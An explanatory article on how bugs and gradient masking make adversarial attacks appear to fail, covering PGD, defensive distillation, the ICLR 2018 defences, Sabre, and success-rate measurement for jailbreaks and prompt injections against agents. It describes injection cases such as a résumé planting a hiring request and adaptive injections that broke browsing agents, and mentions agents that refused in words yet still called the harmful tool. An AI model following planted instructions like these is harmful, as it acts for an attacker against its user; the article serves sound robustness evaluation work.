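# Evaluation bugs that silently disable adversarial attacks

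## What an adversarial test measures, and how an attack can do nothing

An adversarial test measures how often an attacker can make a machine-learning model fail. Testers alter ordinary inputs or tasks with an attack, run the model on them and count the failures. Developers use the failure rate to compare models and judge whether a defence works, and they usually take a low rate as a sign of safety. That inference assumes the attack worked as designed. A coding mistake, or a feature of the model that stops the attacker's search, can break the attack. The test program will often still finish without an error and record each trial as an attack that the model withstood.

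Tests of image classifiers use adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change, or perturbation, that makes the model answer wrongly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, which changed the label from the image classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), formally defines a valid adversarial example as an altered input that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original is at most some small limit, written ε.

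A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformation of a base prompt, such as adding "Begin your answer with 'Sure, here's'" to a harmful request.

Indirect prompt injection targets agents, which are models that read outside material and use tools while doing a task for a user. The attacker plants instructions in that material. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) put an injection in the middle of a Wikipedia article. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) describe a résumé containing a request to hire the candidate.

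For classifiers, testers report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still labels correctly under attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported more than 89% for its best network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For jailbreaks and injections, testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials scored as reaching the attacker's goal. The judge that scores each trial may be a person, a simple text search or another language model.

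Chouldechova and colleagues treat the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, and they distinguish random error in that estimate from systematic error. A larger sample reduces only the random error. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of 41.7 to 58.3%. Ten times as many prompts would narrow the interval, but if half of the attacks were broken, it would narrow around the wrong value.

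### How an attack searches for a harmful input

Attackers of image classifiers need to search for a perturbation because random changes do little. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this using a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output shifts by ε*mn*. Random noise of the same size has an expected shift of zero because the changes tend to cancel. With 10,000 inputs of equal weight, it typically moves the output about a hundredth as far as the attacker's perturbation does.

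Projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for the damaging direction in repeated small steps. Mądry and colleagues made it the reference attack for robustness research, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. Each step computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

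Here $x$ is the original image and $x^{t}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse; it depends on the model's parameters $\theta$, the current image and the true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_{x} L$ gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each pixel's value increases. The function $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction, as +1, −1 or 0, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations the test allows. The projection $\Pi$ moves any image whose perturbation is outside $\mathcal{S}$ to the nearest allowed image. If no pixel may change by more than ε, projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value.

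Mądry and colleagues ran the search from many random starting points inside the allowed region. From every start, the loss rose, levelled off after a few steps, and ended at a similar value.

The formula also shows how an attack can run and achieve nothing. Where the gradient is exactly zero, $\operatorname{sgn}$ returns 0, so $x^{t+1}$ equals $x^{t}$ and the program returns its starting point regardless of the number of steps. If the step size is far too small, such as 0.0001, ten steps can change each pixel by at most 0.001, about a thirtieth of a limit of 8/255. If the sign is wrong, the search lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the right answer. In all three cases, the program finishes normally and returns an image of the right shape, within the limit.

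### From payload to score

The harness is the code that turns an attacker's idea into a published number. It prepares inputs, runs the model or agent, and scores the result. In the résumé attack, a search program first tunes the wording of the planted request. The harness then converts the finished résumé into plain text and places it in the applicant's folder. The agent opens the file while ranking candidates, and the harness checks whether the agent has sent this applicant an offer.

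Suppose the tester runs 100 trials and, with everything working, the agent would send 60 offers because of the planted text and none without it. The table shows how a single hypothetical fault at each link would affect that 60% rate.

| Link | Fault | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Build | The search makes no progress and returns the filler text it started from | 0% |
| Transform | The converter cuts long files short, and half of the requests go with the cut | 30% |
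| Insert | The harness writes every résumé to a folder that the task does not use | 0% |
| Read | The agent settles on a candidate early and opens the file in only 20 trials | 12% |
| Score, too strict | The check looks for a tool name that the agent's software no longer uses | 0% |
| Score, too loose | The check also counts interview invitations, which the agent sends in 20 other trials | 80% |

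In the transform and read rows, we assume that the attack works equally well in the trials it still reaches. All of these faults can occur without stopping the program, because each link still receives and passes on valid text. Beyer and colleagues describe the same problem in real tests of language models, where small differences in formatting change the success rate without raising an obvious error.

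Unlike the other faults, scoring faults can push the attack success rate (ASR) either up or down, and real benchmarks vary a good deal in what they count as a success. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) examines ASB, an agent benchmark that records a success whenever the agent calls a harmful tool. Between 5 and 28% of these recorded successes include a refusal by the agent. The rule is defensible if the call itself does the damage, but it is misleading if readers take the ASR to be the share of agents that went along with the attacker.

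### Undelivered attacks, failed searches and weak attacks

A no-op attack runs and counts as a trial but has no adversarial effect on the model's input. Chouldechova and colleagues write an attack as a transformation of a prompt *P* into a new prompt *P′*. The extreme case of a no-op is the identity transformation, which leaves *P* unchanged. A tester may run it on purpose as a baseline, but it becomes a problem when the harness runs it by accident and records the result under an attack's name.

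Some no-ops are undelivered attacks, in which the payload exists but does not reach the model's input. The transform, insert and read faults in the table are examples. Other no-ops are failed searches, in which the optimiser that should build the perturbation makes no useful progress, so the perturbation that reaches the model is harmless.

Gradient masking causes searches to fail even though adversarial inputs exist, because the gradients are zero, noisy or misleading. Comparing the image sent to the model with the image received would not reveal the failure, since the image was already harmless when it was sent and arrived unchanged. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can make an optimiser fail without shrinking the set of perturbations that would fool the model. An attacker who knows about the masking can often recover a usable direction, for instance by querying the model from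 outside or by using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real component forwards but substitutes a smooth one when computing gradients.

When a defence causes masking, the attack code often contains no bug. The error is in the evaluation, which treats one optimiser's failure as evidence that the model is robust.

A weak attack, unlike a disabled one, delivers a real adversarial instruction or perturbation to the model, but the model mostly withstands it. For example, in *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered prompt injections, most of them from live websites, and checked that each appeared in every form in which an agent might read the page: HTML, Markdown, accessibility tree and screenshot. They then tried the injections unchanged against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of the tasks, depending on the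 agent. Next, a program revised each failed injection based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts per task including the first. The success rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41%.

Testing with fixed injections understated the risk and ranked the agents in the wrong order. Kimi K2 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5, with an attack success rate of 0.59% compared with 2.05%. After adaptation, the rates were 95.41% for Kimi K2 and 30.66% for Sonnet 5.

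Part of such a rise may come from repeated tries, since the adapted figure counts a task as lost if any attempt succeeds. Assuming the same chance of failure on every task and every try gives a rough ceiling on this effect. For Kimi K2, a 0.59% chance would mean that 64 unrevised tries break about 32% of tasks, so revision must account for most of the 95.41%. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives about 73%, well above the observed 30.66%, so repetition alone could in principle explain its rise.

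In practice, a weak attack differs from a no-op in that it needs a better attacker rather than a bug fix. Rewording an injection, for example, does no good if the agent never reads the page. Weak attacks are harder to distinguish from failed searches, because a search that stops early may return something slightly harmful, and whether to call that a failure or a weakness is a matter of degree.

A payload can also be missing because a defence worked. Chen and colleagues also tested one agent behind a detector that replaces a suspicious page with a notice. The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages carrying the original injections, and the attack's first-attempt success rate fell from 4.00% to 1.37%. The score should reflect that blocking. If a bug in the harness had removed the same text, the same low score would have been no evidence about the agent or the detector.

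### Why failures are harder to check than successes

A tester can check a reported success by inspecting the input that caused it. For an image, the tester loads the saved file, measures its distance from the original and runs the classifier again. For an injection, the tester reads the transcript to confirm that the planted text was followed by the unwanted tool call. The tester can also see from the transcript whether the judge was too lenient, for example with an agent that refused in words but still called the tool.

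A failed attack produces no adversarial example to inspect. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) compare a claim of robustness to a claim that something is impossible, because the tester has to rule out every allowed attack, while a single adversarial example refutes the claim. They write that when an attack finds nothing, either the model is robust or the attack was too weak. When an attack on an agent appears to fail, it may also be that the attack text never reached the agent, the judge missed a success, or the agent was unable to do anything at all.

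*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) gives an example of the last of these. Two sets of defences each brought the ASR to zero across 30 malicious scenarios with 12 attack variants. One set required a recorded confirmation for risky actions and checked their parameters, and the agent using it completed all 20 legitimate tasks. The other combined a warning in the prompt with a keyword filter, and its agent completed none. The testbed is small and purpose-built, but one case is enough to show that an ASR of zero can come from an agent that has stopped working.

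In larger tests, failures can be sorted by type. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 runs of an agent. One scoring method marked 5.6% of them as full successes and 2.0% as partial. Another 68.4% ended in an explicit refusal. In 21.6%, the attacker's content reached the model but the record met neither criterion for success. These last runs are worth rereading because they may include ignored attacks, half-finished attacks or successes that the criteria missed. A second scoring method raised partial compliance from 2.0% to 7.3% on the same runs, which suggests that some of the uncertainty came from the scoring.

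### How undelivered attacks dilute the score

Delivery faults often strike only some of the trials. Let *d* be the share of attacks delivered, *p* the success rate among those, and *b* the rate at which the harness records a false success when nothing was delivered. Then

$$\text{measured ASR} = d \cdot p + (1-d) \cdot b$$

The first term comes from trials in which an attack took place. The second comes from trials in which the model received an ordinary input and the harness sometimes scored a success anyway. The table applies the formula to an attack that succeeds 60% of the time when it reaches the model.

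| Delivered (*d*) | Success when delivered (*p*) | False successes (*b*) | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 60% | 0% | 6% |
| 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 60% | 50% | 51% |

An ASR of zero may make somebody suspicious, but a measured 30% looks like an ordinary result for a fairly robust model. An attack that was never delivered can produce that 30% if the judge counts as a success something the agent does in 30% of normal runs. In the last row, nine in ten attacks are not delivered, yet the ASR drops only from 60% to 51%. The measured rate changes with *d* in proportion to the difference between *p* and *b*, so a delivery fault becomes harder to detect as the rate of false successes approaches the rate of real ones. When the two rates are equal, the fault has no effect on the ASR.

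Testers can estimate *b* by running the same tasks with no attack in them. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data to an attacker's server, includes 120 such runs on harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the server. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) also reports no false successes, but in only 20 runs, so the 95% interval extends to 16.1%. The same method gives an upper limit of about 3% for 120 runs.

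For a classifier, *b* is rarely zero, because models mislabel some images even without an attack. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on clean images and 10% under a working attack. If half of the perturbations are lost, its reported robust accuracy is the average of the two, 52.5%, which would look like a strong defence.

Rashidi's main experiment shows dilution. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the planted instruction sat in the output of either the first tool it was expected to call or a later one. At the first tool, the agent followed the instruction in 12 of 20 trials, resisted in 6 and finished before reading it in 2. At the later tool, it followed in 4, resisted in 3 and finished before reading it in 13. The ASR fell from 60% to 20%. Delivery fell from 90% to 35%, while success among delivered attacks fell from 67% to 57%, a difference that means little with only seven delivered attacks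 at the later tool. Had that success rate stayed at 67%, the loss of delivery alone would have lowered the ASR to 23%. The agent had completed its task early and no code was broken, but a reader who saw only the two ASRs could easily have credited the model with resisting attacks it had not read.

The formula has a long history in another setting. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same form to correct for an imperfect judge, following a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from a fallible test. There the unknown is the share of truly positive cases. A tester who has logged delivery wants *p* instead, and gets it by rearranging:

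$$p = \frac{\text{measured ASR} - (1-d) \cdot b}{d}$$

If the measured success rate is 30%, half of the attacks were delivered and there were no false successes, then *p* is 60%. At 10% delivery, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten in *p*, and at zero delivery *p* can't be estimated. *p* also describes only the trials that the attack reached. Applying it to the others assumes that they would have gone the same way, which may be false if the agent reaches the planted text mainly on long or difficult tasks.

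This correction does not account for a failed search. The harmless input is delivered every time, so *d* is 100% and the fault affects only *p*, where it is indistinguishable from a robust model. Delivery logs can't reveal it. To detect it, the tester needs a positive control, a case on which a working attack must succeed.

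## Gradients that vanish: defensive distillation and the ICLR 2018 defences

Defensive distillation is a method of training image classifiers to resist adversarial examples. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it and reported that it cut an attack's success rate on handwritten digits from 95.89% to 0.45%. Within a year, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the adversarial examples still existed, but the attack had stopped finding them, largely for numerical reasons.

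### Training at one temperature, testing at another

The last layers of a classifier compute a score for each label, called a logit, and then turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in an ordinary network. A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Defensive distillation uses a high temperature in training only:

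1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and keep its probabilities as "soft labels". A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected the soft labels to make the model smoother, so that small changes in the input would change its output little. They proved that if the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature shrinks every derivative of the softmax output. They expected this lower sensitivity to persist when the temperature was set back to 1, because the weights do not change, but noted that this needed further formal analysis.

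Their experiments seemed to support this. The attack was JSMA, which makes large changes to a small number of pixels, here at most 112, until the network gives the label the attacker chose. Its success rate on MNIST fell as the training temperature rose, from 91% at temperature 1 to 24.67% at 5, 1.34% at 20 and 0.45% at 100. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.89% without distillation to 5.11% at temperature 100. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed.

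Papernot and colleagues also measured the gradients on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient was smaller than 10<sup>−40</sup> for 8 images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at temperature 100. They took this as evidence of smoothness, and wrote that it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. But they had computed the gradients in 32-bit floating point, which can't represent numbers that small at full precision.

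### Why the gradient becomes zero

The proof about temperature assumes fixed logits, but training changes them. During training, the network divides its logits by 100 before the softmax, so it can only produce confident probabilities if the logits are about 100 times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner checked this by summing the absolute values of the logits for each image. The average sum was 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. At test time the temperature is 1, so the softmax receives these larger logits undivided.

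Two labels are enough to show what follows. Let $z_1$ be the logit of the correct label and $z_2$ that of the wrong one. For cross-entropy, the usual loss, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_1 - 1)\nabla_x z_1 + p_2 \nabla_x z_2 = -p_2\,(\nabla_x z_1 - \nabla_x z_2), \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_1 - z_2}}$$

The bracket holds the direction that the attacker needs, and $p_2$ only scales it.

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network, tested at temperature 1 | Distilled network, logits divided by 100 |
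|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3 and −2 | 300 and −200 | 3 and −2 |
| Gap | 5 | 500 | 5 |
| Exact $p_2$ | 0.0067 | 7 × 10<sup>−218</sup> | 0.0067 |
| $p_2$ in 32-bit arithmetic | 0.0067 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| Computed gradient | Small but usable | Exactly zero | Small but usable |

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10<sup>−45</sup>, so in the middle column the computer stores $p_2$ as 0 and $p_1$ as exactly 1, and both terms of the gradient become 0. Any gap above about 104 has this effect. A gradient of exactly zero stops PGD, but a tiny one would not, because PGD uses only the sign of each entry.

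The last column shows a way to avoid the vanishing gradients. Dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the rescaled network gives every image the same label as the original. An attacker can therefore search for an adversarial image on the rescaled network and use it against the original. Resetting the temperature to 1 also left every label unchanged, so it can't have made the network more robust.

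*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) demonstrates the effect with 100 iterations of PGD. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robustness. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu (2025) traces overestimated robustness to rounding and to numbers too small to store, and proposes a loss with a scaling factor to reduce both errors.

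### How Carlini and Wagner changed the attack

JSMA has two versions, and both fail on distilled networks. One follows the gradient of the softmax output, but that gradient is almost always zero on these networks. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they had used this version against distillation.

The other version uses the logits themselves, which avoids the zeros but treats a change in any logit as equally important. Suppose changing a pixel would raise the target label's logit by 10 and the least likely label's logit by 15. The attack would reject the pixel, even though the least likely label would still have a probability of practically zero. Distillation makes such mistakes worse because it increases the size of the logits.

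Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the training temperature before taking the gradient of the softmax output. They also simplified the attack to pick pixels one at a time instead of in pairs. On MNIST at temperature 100, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, compared with 0.45% for the original, and altered 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% and altered 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the comparison does not prove that distillation makes a network weaker, but it gives no sign that distillation offers any protection.

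Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed this with three new attacks, all of which succeeded on 100% of the images they tried. They also repeated the temperature experiment on MNIST. JSMA again did worse as the temperature rose, but with one of the new attacks, the average size of the perturbation needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). The original curve therefore showed JSMA failing at higher temperatures and was little evidence of the network's robustness.

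Distillation may have had some real effect on CIFAR-10. With randomly chosen target labels, the attack needed an average perturbation (Euclidean distance) of 0.60 on the distilled network and 0.33 on the ordinary one. But it still succeeded every time, whereas the original evaluation had reported a success rate of 5.11%.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They built adversarial images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, then tested them on the distilled network. When that confidence was high enough, the distilled network misclassified every image too.

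In the month the first break appeared, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also resisted the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step along the sign of the gradient. This was weak support, since that attack needs the same gradient and mostly gets zeros as well. However, Carlini and Wagner found that dividing the logits did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and they could not explain why. A year later, *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade the defence, linked it to gradient masking and proposed a variant.

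### Three types of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found similar problems in most of the defences they examined from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking caused by a defence's design, and distinguish three types.

- **Shattered gradients** do not exist or are wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative or that is numerically unstable. Distillation's zeros are of the unstable kind.
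- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence alters the input or the network at random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations. Working backwards, the program multiplies one factor per step, and a factor of 0.5 repeated 100 times is about 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>.

**Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** deals with shattered gradients, such as those caused by thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, the entry in position *k* is 1 if the pixel is brighter than *k*/10, so a pixel of 0.62 becomes 1111110000. A pixel of 0.63 gives the same row. The derivative of the encoding is therefore zero except at the thresholds, where it does not exist.

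BPDA substitutes a sloping function for each entry, here the amount by which the pixel exceeds *k*/10, or zero if it doesn't. The slope is 1 for the six entries that are on and 0 for the other four. One step of the attack on this pixel then runs as follows:

1. Encode the pixel with the real, stepped function, run the classifier and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the classifier to find how the loss depends on each of the ten entries. Suppose the values for the six entries that are on add up to −0.4.
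3. At the encoding, multiply by the slopes of the substitute instead of the true slopes. The true ones would give 0. The substitute gives −0.4.
4. Take a PGD step. The sign is negative, so a step of 0.01 lowers the pixel to 0.61.
5. Start again with the real encoding.

After three such steps the pixel is at 0.59, the sixth entry switches off, and the loss can change. The pixel has moved by 0.03, within the limit of 0.031 that Athalye and colleagues used. Although the gradient is only approximate, a successful attack is still valid because the real defence classifies the final image. The substitute should be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence, PixelDefend.

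For defences that filter an image and return something close to the original, an attacker can use a simpler substitute, which sets the output equal to the input and so has a slope of 1.

**Averaging over random transformations** deals with stochastic gradients. One ICLR defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. A gradient from one run tells the attacker how to fool the classifier at that size and position, and the next run uses another. The attacker needs an image that works on average, and can estimate the right direction by averaging the gradients over *n* random draws $t_1, \dots, t_n$:

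$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\,[f(t(x))] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The paper that introduced the resizing defence tested it against an attack using a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out the broader attack, drawing new random sizes and positions at every step. They counted an image as a success only if the classifier misclassified it ten times out of ten, and still reduced accuracy to zero.

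**Reparameterisation** is an attack technique meant for vanishing and exploding gradients. Defense-GAN, another of the ICLR defences, uses a network that generates images of digits. The defence searches for the generated image closest to the input and classifies that image instead, so a gradient has to pass back through every step of the search. The attacker avoids this by looking for an adversarial image only among those the generator can produce, which the search should leave unchanged.

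This worked against an idealised Defense-GAN, though it took a perturbation 1.46 times as large as the one needed to fool an undefended classifier. It failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose imprecise search slightly changes even a generated image, and that was enough to spoil the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA and succeeded on 45% of images. They also used BPDA against PixelDefend, whose gradients vanish for a similar reason, so the list's pairing of three remedies with three types is only approximate.

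### The nine ICLR 2018 defences

Athalye and colleagues studied nine papers accepted at ICLR that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. They excluded defences with a mathematical proof of robustness. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers reported that their new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. The table gives three examples, in which the new attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031.

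| Defence | Data | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

"Completely" slightly overstates the result for PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy under attack. Another of the six was a statistic for studying adversarial examples, which its designers said they had not intended as a defence.

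Thermometer encoding also weakened adversarial training, in which the developer trains a network on attacked images. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding keeps about 50%. The combined network had trained on images from an attack that largely failed, which inflated its reported accuracy and also meant that it had not learned to resist a working attack.

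In the designers' own results, adversarial images built on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the direct attack, which had full access to the model. This was a clue that the direct attack was not working properly. Athalye and colleagues list several such symptoms, which testers now use as checks.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not push their accuracy below what the original papers had claimed. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

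### An error in the re-evaluation

Athalye and colleagues also made a mistake when they attacked stochastic activation pruning (SAP), a defence that switches off some of a network's neurons at random, keeping those with larger outputs more often. They reported reducing the defended network's accuracy to 0%. Two years later, Dhillon, who had led the work on SAP, and Carlini reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) that the attack had run against Carlini's faulty implementation of the defence.

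Unlike the real SAP, the copy did not average its predictions over many random runs. To reach the published accuracy on clean images without averaging, Carlini had doubled the number of neurons drawn in each layer, which weakened the randomness. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for a different setting should have revealed the error. Once they had corrected the copy, the 2018 attack no longer worked, and SAP's published accuracy held up. Even with over 10,000 steps, the attack produced its target label less than half of the time.

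They then looked for gradient masking. Adversarial images made using the same network without SAP fooled the defended network 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack did, which suggested that the undefended network's gradients were more useful for the attack. So they applied SAP in the forward pass but left it out when computing gradients, a form of BPDA, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

The original conclusion about SAP was therefore right, although the evidence for it was wrong for two years. Dhillon and Carlini found the error only because both teams had released their code. They also warn that BPDA does not always help, because it follows an incorrect gradient and careless use often makes an attack worse.

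### A bug in the evaluation or a property of the defence?

In distillation, the zeros come from the trained network and the number format together, not from a bug in the attack code. In 64-bit arithmetic, $p_2$ in the worked example would still be a usable positive number. Masking is in this sense a property of the system under test, but it is still an evaluation error to count the failed search as robustness.

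That error is the same whether or not a defence's designers intended to mask the gradients. For k-Winners-Take-All, the designers deliberately chose a discontinuous function to make the gradients useless, and they reported 50.0% accuracy when the defence was combined with adversarial training. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

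A defence based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable, apparently by accident. The paper had cited the defence's accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. An attack that removed the unstable operations, used a better loss and made more attempts per image reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%.

Masking can also occur without a defence, so testers can't rule it out just because a model has had only standard training. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks failed on all three of their convolutional networks, and some images were still classified correctly even when the attacker could change them without limit. Numerical instability had again turned the gradients into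 zeros. The researchers fixed the attack by using a loss that compares the logits directly. They knew of no earlier case of masking outside a defence.

A defender has several possible replies to a break of this kind:

- **The attack assumes too much.** The designers of one ICLR defence, which rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, suggested that it may be stronger if the attacker does not know the exact process. This is a fair reply if the original claim was limited in that way. Athalye and colleagues tested each defence under the conditions that its own paper had set, which mostly closes off this reply for the 2018 cases. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time, since an attack that takes ten seconds instead of one still works.
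- **The attacker tested something else.** SAP shows that this can be true. It obliges the attacker to reproduce the defence's published accuracy with its published settings.
- **Some robustness remains.** Defense-GAN kept 55%, and nobody can tell from that figure alone how much is real and how much a better attack would remove.
- **The true gradients work.** If an attack through the real defence does as well as one that uses substitutes, masking is a less likely explanation. *Keep It Real* (2025) makes this case for defences that compress an image before classifying it, although at the largest perturbations a substitute sometimes did better.

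### Whether practice had improved by 2020

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. By their account, the share of defences whose designers had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They nevertheless pushed the accuracy of all thirteen well below the published figures. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. Not every defence failed completely. The stronger version of one, which used adversarially trained detectors, fell from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that anyone could lower it much further.

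No new techniques were necessary. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had stopped after too few steps. One defence had logits near 0 for the top label and near −200 for the others, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distillation. Dividing the logits, the remedy from 2016, lowered its accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so a tester who stopped there would have reported a modest but apparently genuine defence. Tramèr and colleagues had to write a new loss based on how this network chooses its labels, which brought accuracy below 0.5%.

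In another case the fault was in the attack code. The designers had written their own version of PGD and left out the sign function, so the size of each step depended on the gradient's magnitude. With cross-entropy, the gradient can shrink to 10<sup>−5</sup> or less when the network is confident, and the attack then barely changes the image. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a loss based on the logits. Tramèr and colleagues normally see a gap of a few percentage points between the two losses, so this larger gap led them to read the code. The designers replied that they had left the sign function out on purpose.

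## Sabre: four releases, four ways the attack was disabled

Sabre is a defence that processes an image before a classifier labels it. Diallo and Patras (2024) presented it in *Sabre* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading conference on computer security. Sabre first filters the input's frequencies, which range from broad shapes to fine detail, and then reconstructs the input with a neural network. According to a summary of their talk, the main claim is that Sabre closes the gap between accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy under attack, even when the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters.

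In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced Sabre's results to a bug in the evaluation code. Changing one line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%. Diallo and Patras then altered the defence, Carlini broke the new version with another small change, and this happened twice more. In each of the four versions, the attack followed a gradient that was either zero or misleading.

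### Warning signs in the published results

The paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged. If both tests used the same classifier, doing so would have lowered accuracy to 83%, so the paper's attacks were less effective than no attack.

PGD, which takes many small steps, also did worse than an attack that takes a single large one. PGD should do better because it can correct course between steps, but a bad gradient can make it do worse. A single large step always moves each pixel by the full ε, and some of those moves will do damage by luck. If the gradient's sign keeps changing from step to step, PGD goes back and forth and may finish close to where it started.

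The third sign was Sabre's reported accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.5, where each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), may change by up to 0.5. Two sources give different figures for this accuracy, and both are impossible. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* gives 92.66%, and *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024), a blog post published with that paper, gives over 60%.

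### Why no classifier can beat guessing at ε = 0.5

Pixel values are never more than 0.5 away from 0.5, which is mid-grey. At ε = 0.5, an attacker may therefore turn every picture into the same plain grey image, leaving the classifier no way to tell a 3 from an 8.

If the classifier labels the grey image "3", it will be right on the threes and wrong on everything else. Its accuracy would be 10% if all ten digits were equally common. In the MNIST test set they vary slightly. Ones make up 1,135 of the 10,000 images, so a classifier that always answered "1" would get 11.35%.

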